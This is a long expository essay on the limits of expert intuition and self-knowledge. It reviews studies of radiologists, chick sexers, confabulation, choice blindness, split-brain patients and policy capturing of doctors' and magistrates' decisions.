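The effect can even appear years before a diagnosis. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that other radiologists had reported as normal, from women who later developed breast cancer. The 23 radiologists did better than chance at sensing that something was wrong, even in images where they could not have pointed to anything visibly wrong.

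Nobody has yet found a simple rule that explains these impressions, but *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) predicted them from computer measurements of the whole image. The cause may be the texture of the breast tissue. If so, researchers might one day describe what radiologists respond to, but the description could be a long list of measurements that no radiologist would recognise.

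### A short lesson in chick sexing

Chick sexing is also reputed to be impossible to explain, but much of it depends on one visible difference. Novices given a one-page lesson by Biederman and Shiffrar scored higher than professionals on the same pictures.

The instructed novices scored higher than the professionals on the pictures, but they had not become better at sexing live chicks. The pictures came from articles on unusual chicks, and the five professionals never missed the most common types. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore also weighted the scores by how often each type occurs in ordinary flocks. This narrowed the gap, and the instructed novices scored 89.8% to the professionals' 84.1%. Most of the professionals disliked working from pictures, and they reported accuracies above 99% with live birds.

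The pattern of mistakes is better evidence about what the professionals were doing, and it suggests that the lesson captured much of what they could see in the pictures. The correlation between the professionals and the instructed novices was 0.82. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the professionals into two groups at random, the correlation between the groups was only 0.57. This does not establish that the novices resembled the professionals more than the professionals resembled each other, because there were only five professionals, and one person's odd choices could have lowered the 0.57 a good deal.

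Professionals had learned the skill much more slowly. They said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, while sexing about a million birds a year. They learned on live chicks, with an expert checking their results. Much of the later learning concerned rare shapes, including one group found in only about one male in 170. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of such shapes would let learners study them without waiting for them to turn up.

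The lesson worked because the difference is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. People can recognise a bulge from almost any angle, but they are poor at judging exact lengths or degrees of curvature. Biederman and Shiffrar's other example is a set of seven tanks, some from NATO countries and some from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Most people can't tell the two groups apart until they hear that the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets with completely rounded backs, but then they can sort all seven.

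Biederman and Shiffrar found the difference in the chicks, though they needed Carlson's help. So an expert's failure to explain a skill is weak evidence that nobody can explain it. But a one-page lesson may never be enough for skills that depend on many faint clues at once, as the radiologists' first impressions seem to.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

People often have to decide whether to rely on an expert before anyone has analysed the expert's skill. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, took up this problem with Klein, who had studied experts whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions that must hold before people should trust intuition.

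One condition is that the environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues. An infant with an infection very probably shows early signs of it, even if nobody has listed them. Publicly available information is unlikely to show how well a particular share will do, because buyers and sellers would already have used it and changed the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a nurse's hunch about an infant more than a trader's hunch about a share. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can still learn which bets pay off over time.

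The other condition is that the person has had enough practice to learn the clues, with quick and clear feedback. Chick sexers had both. They handled about a million birds a year, hatcheries kept records of their mistakes, and when sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check its sex. Radiologists may wait much longer for feedback, since a cancer they miss may not be found until the patient's next screening.

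Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had an intuition that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like this "wicked", because people learn the wrong lesson from experience.

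An expert's confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

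Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. An interviewer who sees that a candidate stands up straight, speaks firmly and looks people in the eye may form a clear picture of a leader. But these signs largely overlap, and they may all be poor predictors of how the candidate will act in battle.

A mistaken intuition feels no different from a sound one. In a well-known puzzle that Kahneman and Klein cite, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, an answer that comes to mind as readily as a good move comes to a chess master. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less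 selective ones.

Experts can be very good at noticing that a situation is unusual, as the captain in the burning house did. Kahneman and Klein argue that recognising when their own judgement is unreliable is different, because they would have to detect where that judgement came from. They add that some experts know their limits, especially in jobs with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Weather forecasters, for example, typically refuse to make predictions outside their area. But an outsider who hears only a confident answer cannot tell whether the expert giving it knows their limits.

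A better test is to look at the task and how the person learned it. Each kind of judgement needs its own test, because few professionals are equally skilled at everything they do. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Years of being right about companies may make the analyst sound equally convincing about shares.

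## How people produce explanations of their own choices

Experts who cannot observe how they reached a judgement can usually give reasons for it. Psychologists have investigated where such reasons come from mostly by studying students and members of the public making simple choices. An experimenter can change one thing, such as the order of goods on a table, and check whether people mention it when explaining their choice.

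In the most influential account, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their feelings and choices by judging what would plausibly make anyone feel or act that way, using general theories they share with those around them. People asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to them, but they will answer fluently when asked why they like a friend or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe their own thinking any better in the second case than in the first. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that their worst enemies were not there.

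This kind of explanation can be correct, since people often do enjoy parties because of the guests. A correct explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson require the person's explanation to be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. Someone who passes such a test seems to have privileged access, meaning information about their own mental processes that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks.

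### Causes that people overlook

Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings, supposedly for a consumer survey, and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

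The shoppers could see where each pair of stockings lay, but they apparently did not think of position as a reason to prefer one pair to another. People expect a preference to be based on qualities such as the knit or the sheerness.

In an older experiment, people chose the more plausible of two causes and got it wrong. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

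After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants said that the moving cord had helped. But even they may have been guessing. Maier had also shown some people a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint said that the decoy had helped and the moving cord had not. The decoy looks more like the solution than the moving cord does, because the solution also involves a weight on a cord.

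People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what makes writing moving.

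Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared participants with observers more fully. Women read a long job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who had not seen the application, said how such details would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative number means the two tended to go in opposite directions.

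| Rating | Readers' reports and the actual influence | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers could guess it too, since everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. The observers' guesses correlated with the actual influence at 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers were mostly wrong about what had influenced them but still agreed with the observers. This pattern is Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence that people use shared theories to explain themselves. However, each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a single surprising detail could change it a lot.

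### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life. They admit that they were not very good at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

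A deeper problem is that the experiments measure effects on groups, while each explanation is about one person's choice. In another of the studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide." But of every 20 students who gave the expected answer after learning the pairs, about ten would have given it anyway. The experimenter cannot tell which ten, so a student who mentioned his mother may well have been right.

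In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, defined causation incorrectly and stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. The last objection seems too strong, because it would count against Nisbett and Wilson if participants were clearly better than observers at explaining the participants' choices.

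Smith and Miller also suspected that the theory served to protect earlier work by Nisbett and others. In an experiment by Storms and Nisbett, people with insomnia took a dummy pill at bedtime. Those who believed it would make them alert said they fell asleep 28% faster than usual, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. But they did not remember blaming the pill, and attributed their better sleep to things like having finished an exam. This is evidence against the proposed explanation, unless people cannot report such thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson reply that what the participants heard about the pill must have affected their sleep somehow, and that the participants never mentioned it.

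Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticise research on unconscious influences, partly because many studies tested awareness poorly. Someone who knew why they made a choice may seem unaware if researchers ask too late or about the wrong thing. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept this criticism but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has shown that an "intelligent" unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

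*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in *Philosophy*, argues that the stocking study asked people about the wrong thing, because introspection should tell people about the process of deciding, not about what caused that process. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If so, a shopper could correctly report comparing the stockings and being most impressed by the last pair, without knowing that the order had made it more impressive. The article also argues that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision.

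This may show that introspection can be accurate, but the shoppers' explanations are still incomplete. A shop that asked its customers why the stockings on the right sold best would get the wrong answer. Similarly, a doctor may correctly report that a patient looked worse than the others without realising that this was because the previous patient had looked so well.

### Defending a choice one never made

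Researchers can avoid the problem of groups by catching an individual giving a reason that cannot be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

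People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were not significantly more likely to notice when the two faces were less similar. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons people gave for faces they had not chosen as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for faces they had chosen.

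Some of the reasons were clearly false, such as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman explained that they liked her dark hair. Other reasons evidently came from memory of the original choice, such as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many others were too general to tie to either face. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had been cited constantly but had not led to a sustained programme of experiments.

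The effect extends beyond faces. Hall (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half the switches.

These experiments show that healthy people can give a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, but not that the reasons people give for their real choices are usually false. For example, someone could choose a face because of the smile, forget this a few seconds later, and then describe whatever face they are holding. Still, a listener would have trouble telling the true reason from the false one.

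It is also unclear how many people the swaps fooled. A false explanation counts as confabulation only if the person believes it, and some people may notice the swap and play along. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer. The researchers made a swap after eight of the 30 choices. In an experiment with colour photographs, people mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned.

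Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during that experiment. Nine of the ten later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. If those eight were telling the truth, they had knowingly made up their reasons. Pupils tend to widen when someone is surprised, and participants' pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not the participant said anything.

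The results were less clear with faces. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified, which could mean that they noticed and then forgot, or that their brains detected something without their being aware of it. Identifying a swap afterwards is also imperfect evidence of having noticed it at the time, since people who know that swaps took place may be able to work out which pictures they did not choose.

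Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up among participants in the original study. Those participants may also have been easier to fool than people who choose on a computer, which can make mistakes, because someone holding a photograph has little reason to doubt that it is the one they pointed to. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of the adolescents detected a change at the time, and more than half reported one when researchers asked afterwards. Choice blindness probably occurs, but studies that count only immediate objections are likely to exaggerate it.

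### Explanations from half a brain

Some split-brain patients have given explanations that could not have come from memories of the real cause. Surgeons had treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Gazzaniga (1998) explains that each half receives visual information from the opposite side of a person's view and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls nearly all speech.

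W. W. Norton's *The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization* describes the best-known test, in which the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snow scene. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When the researcher asked why, the patient correctly said that the claw went with the chicken. But the speaking half of the brain had not seen the snow, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning up after chickens.

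Patients also invented reasons for their own movements. In an experiment described in Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, researchers show the instruction "Walk" only to the right half of the brain. The patient gets up and, when asked why, says something like "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." Michael Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the person does.

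These cases avoid the main problem with the stocking study, because the researcher knows both the real cause and that the speaking half of the brain never received information about it. They are weaker evidence about everyone else. Most of the research comes from a dozen or so patients, according to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*. In a healthy brain, the two halves share information, so the speaking half would normally receive the information about the snow. The cases show that a brain can produce a sensible explanation without information about the real cause, but they don't show how often healthy brains do this.

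### Comparing choosers with observers

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how much people know about their ordinary choices. Across five studies with 1,144 members of the American public, some people made choices and others tried to work out how the first group had chosen. In two of the studies, each person made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between films by features such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

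Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best predicted the person's actual choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20, and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. One that scores 0.5 and 0.9 has a value of 0.555, so this person should choose the larger home.

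People often take shortcuts instead. They may look at only one feature, give equal weight to every feature they consider, or notice which home is better on each feature without considering by how much. Someone who gave size and kitchen quality equal weight would choose the smaller home in this example, because its scores add up to 1.4 and the larger home's to 1.1. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people used the standard method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have misjudged how well people understood their own choices.

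The weights people reported were close to the weights their choices revealed. The average correlation was 0.80 in one rental study, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the rental studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. When everyone who relied on a single feature was excluded from the three studies, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% that Morris and colleagues would expect from guessing.

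To test for privileged access, the researchers matched people who had chosen homes or films with observers, a comparison that researchers also use with language models. Each observer saw all of one person's choices, whereas Nisbett and Bellows had given observers only a brief description of the situation. Observers also earned more money for judging that person's weights and method more accurately. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but still did better. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, against about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. They were also more accurate about which shortcuts they had used.

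The observers' success shows that someone can learn a lot from the choices alone, and the choosers may have done some of this too. They may also have already known things about themselves, such as that they would hate to live in a small home. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and background did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues therefore think that people probably had some direct awareness of how they chose, though they accept that their results do not prove this. They suggest changing people's choices with a subtle visual cue and checking whether people can report the change, which would make the test more like the stocking study.

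The results surprised other researchers. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists, none of whom knew about the task, to predict the average correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest average prediction, 0.32. However, the scientists accurately predicted how many people would report their shortcuts correctly.

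These were everyday choices. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed everything they could take into account. Experts often have no such list. A radiologist who senses that a mammogram looks wrong may be responding to something nobody has named, in which case they cannot simply rate how much it mattered.

The stocking study and the rental studies can both be right, because they measured different things. A shopper might accurately report caring more about sheerness than about colour without knowing that position affected the choice.

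### When self-reports tend to be accurate

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would explain themselves correctly when they had noticed the real cause, found it plausible and had few other plausible causes to consider. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you know why you dislike them. The rental studies also made it easy to notice what mattered, since people could see every feature and would probably consider each one a good reason for choosing a home.

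People should be worse at reporting causes that do not seem like reasons, such as the order in which they saw things or a contrast with the previous case. They may also miss the significance of something that did not happen, such as a friend failing to smile. Tone of voice and posture are easy to overlook because people have few words for them. Nisbett and Wilson add that people expect large effects to have large causes. Storms and Nisbett interviewed people with insomnia, who tended to blame stress or anxiety and overlook things like a hot bedroom.

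What people say can also differ from what guides their movements. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe joggers who judged a hill to be steeper after a long run than before it. But when they tilted a board to match the slope, they were as accurate after the run as before.

People explain a choice more accurately when asked soon afterward, before they forget what they noticed and fill the gap with a standard explanation. It also helps to ask about things they can observe, such as what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to do, which they know much better than an observer does. They can often report thoughts that came to mind along the way, but these may explain less than they seem to. One man told Nisbett and Wilson that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He may have been right, but he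 could not say how he remembered his uncle's surname.

People's belief that they have insight into their own choices is not a good sign that they do. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate.

Training can make explanations more accurate by teaching people which factors should count. Nisbett and Wilson think this is why clinical psychologists and stockbrokers have some idea of how they weigh information. But these professionals might have given the same explanation before seeing any cases, by remembering what they were taught.

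## Comparing what professionals say with what they do

The renters described above could report fairly accurately which features of a home had mattered to them. Professionals often weigh more information, and their stated reasons matter more to other people. Psychologists compare those reasons with the professionals' decisions using a method called policy capturing. A person's policy here is the way their decisions depend on the information they receive. The method grew out of work by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). Hammond studied how clinicians use cues, the pieces of information available to them.

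### Capturing one doctor's policy

Suppose a doctor reads about 100 imaginary patients and says how likely, from 0 to 100, they would be to prescribe each one a drug to lower cholesterol. Every description gives the same four cues: cholesterol level, diabetes, family history of heart disease, and age. The researcher then fits an equation of the form

judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are a patient's values on the k cues. The researcher chooses the b's, called coefficients, to bring the equation as close as possible to the doctor's answers (strictly, to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible). Suppose the result is

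likelihood = −160 + 28 × cholesterol + 10 × diabetes + 2 × family history + 0 × age

Diabetes and family history count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a diabetic patient with a cholesterol level of 7.0 and no family history, the equation gives −160 + 196 + 10 = 46.

The coefficients cannot be compared directly because the cues have different units, such as years of age and points of cholesterol, so the researcher multiplies each coefficient by its cue's standard deviation among the patients and converts the results into shares of 100. Finally, the doctor divides 100 points among the cues to show how much each one mattered.

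| Cue | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product | Fitted weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 28 | 0.5 | 14 | 70 | 40 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Family history | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Age | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Psychologists call the agreement between the last two columns self-insight. This doctor understates the importance of cholesterol by 30 points and gives 10 points to age, which made no difference. The error could change who gets treated. A second patient of the same age as the diabetic one, with a cholesterol level of 7.5 but no diabetes or family history, would score 50 on the equation, so the doctor would be more inclined to treat them than the diabetic patient. A colleague who followed the doctor's stated weights would put the diabetic patient first.

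### Why the measure matters

Whether this doctor has good self-insight depends on how one measures it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Order of importance of the four cues | Identical |
| Correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.93 |
| Correlation between the judgements each set of weights would produce | 0.89 |
| Points given to the wrong cues | 30 out of 100 |
| Cues the doctor claims to use, and cues that had any effect | 4 and 3 |

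The 0.89 assumes that the cues are unrelated to each other. A correlation between the two sets of weights ignores how spread out the weights in each set are, so a researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that the doctor had excellent self-insight. The correlation would still be 0.93 if the doctor had stated weights of 28, 26, 24 and 22, which treat the four cues as almost equally important. The high correlations that Morris and colleagues found among renters could therefore hide errors of this kind.

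In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) reviewed earlier studies and found that people typically understate the weight they give to a few major cues and overstate the weight they give to minor ones. They also claim to use more cues than they do. In one study, 98% of students who rated nations on four cues said they had used all four, but only 26% had. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements ranged from 0.2 in one study to about 0.7 in another.

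Researchers can also test whether a professional's stated weights predict their decisions better than equal weights, which treat all the cues alike. In most studies that made this comparison, stated weights did better. A 1986 study of 89 physicians judging cases of rheumatoid arthritis, which Harries includes in the review, was an exception. On average, fitted weights explained 73% of the variation in a physician's judgements, equal weights 41% and stated weights 39%. Equal weights did better than stated weights for 49 of the physicians.

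The way researchers ask for the weights seems to matter less. In 1975, Cook and Stewart tried seven methods, including dividing up 100 points and comparing cues in pairs, with faculty members and graduate students judging applications. With three cues, the stated weights explained between 72% and 76% of the variation, whatever the method. With seven cues, they explained between 49% and 58%.

### Doctors prescribing for high cholesterol

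Jonathan Evans (not the Evans who tested radiologists), Harries and colleagues (1995) tested the cholesterol example with real doctors in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*. They gave 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, 130 imaginary patients described by 13 cues. Immediately afterwards, the doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had affected their decisions. The table compares these ratings with the 33 sets of decisions that the researchers could analyse. A fitted weight of 0 means that a cue had no effect, and 1 means that it determined the decision entirely.

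| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it detectably did (of 33) | Median stated rating | Average fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Diseased arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
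| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |

Almost every doctor said they considered family history, but it detectably affected the decisions of only seven. Diabetes received the same median rating as family history, although its average effect was more than twice as large. The patient's wishes, which are not a medical risk factor, had the second largest average effect.

The doctors were usually right when they said that a cue had made no difference, but they were less reliable when they said that one had mattered a lot. The shoppers in the stocking study, by contrast, were wrong to deny that position had influenced them. The doctors may have done better because the cues they ruled out were on a list in front of them. Policy capturing can measure only the cues that the researcher has recorded, so it would miss an influence like the order of the stockings unless someone had thought to include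 it.

Evans and colleagues probably go a little too far when they say that doctors ignored relevant risk factors. With 130 cases, a weight below about 0.1 would usually be too small to distinguish from chance, so some doctors may have given family history a little weight. The patients were also invented, and only about a quarter of the doctors approached took part. Still, small effects would not explain why doctors rated family history as highly as diabetes.

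The researchers' explanation is that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but could not combine so many in their heads. Harries found a similar limit for several types of prescription and judgements of heart disease risk. On average, only about four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced a doctor.

The findings on smoking show why one should still ask professionals for their reasons. Although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, 19 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and this was detectable in the decisions of 11. Some thought that treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient smoked. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, or saw no reason to help people who would not help themselves. Any of these reasons could produce the same negative weight, so policy capturing can show that smoking counted against a patient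 but not why.

### What the stated weights describe

The doctors' statements may describe what they looked at rather than what affected their decisions. In a second task, Harries hid the cues and let 30 doctors choose which ones to see for each patient. The doctors' stated weights resembled the cues they chose to see more closely than the cues that influenced their decisions. A doctor who always checks family history could sincerely report that it matters, even if seeing it rarely changes the decision. This fits the evidence that people can report what they attended to better than what caused their choice.

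Doctors also seem to draw on a shared idea of what should matter. Their stated policies were more alike than their actual policies, as one would expect if they had all learned from similar textbooks. Nisbett and Wilson's observers agreed with participants for a similar reason. The two explanations are compatible, since a doctor who believes that family history matters will make sure to look at it.

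Alternatively, people may know their own policies but be bad at turning them into numbers, much as one can recognise a face without being able to describe it. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty tested this with students who had judged possible room-mates. They showed the students the policies of everyone in the study, and the students picked out their own far more often than expected by chance. People may therefore have more insight than their stated weights suggest.

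But recognition is hard to interpret. Someone who cares unusually strongly about one thing, such as whether a room-mate smokes, could find their policy by looking for that one weight, while someone with a typical policy might fail because several other policies look the same. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 family doctors, who were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had inferred from their decisions. Harries rejected the idea that doctors have an accurate picture of their policies but cannot express it.

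However, in a 1983 study by Ekegren, people described their judgement policies to fellow participants well enough for the listeners to reproduce their judgements, so some of the apparent lack of insight may come from how researchers interpret stated weights. Harries doubts that this explains much, because some people show good insight when researchers ask them in exactly the same way.

### Stockbrokers and magistrates

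A weighted sum can also predict someone's decisions well even if they don't decide that way. Hoffman, who in 1960 proposed the method of dividing 100 points, called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they resemble a person's judgement but need not follow the same steps. Morris and colleagues found that many people do not use a weighted sum even for everyday choices.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, looked for a more complicated process in two stockbrokers, who rated the growth prospects of shares using 11 factors. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors. For instance, a broker might regard rising profits as a good sign only if the company has little debt. An equation that gives profits a single weight would describe this broker incorrectly, and the broker would explain the judgment better by saying "it depends on the debt".

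Brokers might also lose insight as they gain experience, if practice makes their judgements automatic. Harries raises this possibility for experts in general. Another study of investment decisions, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, is a weak basis for conclusions about how experience affects insight. The paper describes its experiment as an illustration of a method rather than a finished investigation, because of the limited sample and the particular cases used.

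Magistrates' decisions may follow a rule much simpler than a weighted sum. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Mandeep Dhami studied how English magistrates decide whether to release defendants on bail before trial, using individual magistrates' decisions on invented cases and decisions by benches of magistrates in real ones. Dhami compared two weighted models with the matching heuristic, a rule that checks a few facts in a fixed order. As soon as one points towards a restrictive decision, such as custody, the rule gives that decision and ignores everything else. If none does, the defendant gets unconditional bail.

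The matching heuristic described and predicted the magistrates' decisions better than either weighted model. Under such a rule, an objection from the prosecution might settle a case before the defendant's home or job had any effect. A magistrate who claimed to have weighed all the information would then be wrong, though perhaps sincere, since they may well have listened to all of it. The doctors who looked at family history without using it may also have believed that it affected their decisions.

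Magistrates may not actually apply the matching heuristic in their heads. Like a weighted sum, it is a model fitted to their decisions, and another process could produce the same pattern. It also doesn't always fit best. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) analysed 639 files from traffic courts and did not reproduce Dhami's finding that the matching heuristic does better than a weighted model. These judges were sentencing offenders, which may require a different approach from deciding on bail.

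Harries tested whether the gap between the doctors' stated and actual policies came from modelling their judgements as a weighted sum, and concluded that it did not. In other studies, people described their policies as rules or in interviews, but these descriptions also predicted their decisions less well than a fitted weighted sum did. So the weighted sum may misdescribe how professionals think, but this does not seem to be the main reason their accounts differ from it.

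### Cues that go together

Fitted weights can be unreliable when cues are correlated. Suppose that, in a set of cases, the overweight patients are exactly the ones with high blood pressure. A doctor who responds only to body weight and a doctor who responds only to blood pressure would make identical decisions, and no analysis could tell them apart. A weaker correlation causes a milder version of the problem. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty about each one's fitted weight is about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated, so a few different answers from the doctor could shift much of the fitted weight from one cue to the other.

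Evans and colleagues avoided this by generating their patients at random, so that no two cues had a correlation of 0.20 or more. This made the weights easier to interpret but the cases less like real ones. Because one type of cholesterol closely tracks the total, they also gave the doctors only the total, without the breakdown by type that doctors would normally check before prescribing.

Unrealistic cases may make people seem to know less about their own judgement than they do. In Reilly and Doherty's study, the weights people said they gave to cues agreed better with the weights fitted to their judgements when the cues were correlated as they are in real life than when they were independent. This held for both six and twelve cues. Perhaps people learn about their own judgement from familiar cases, and that knowledge applies less well to unfamiliar ones.

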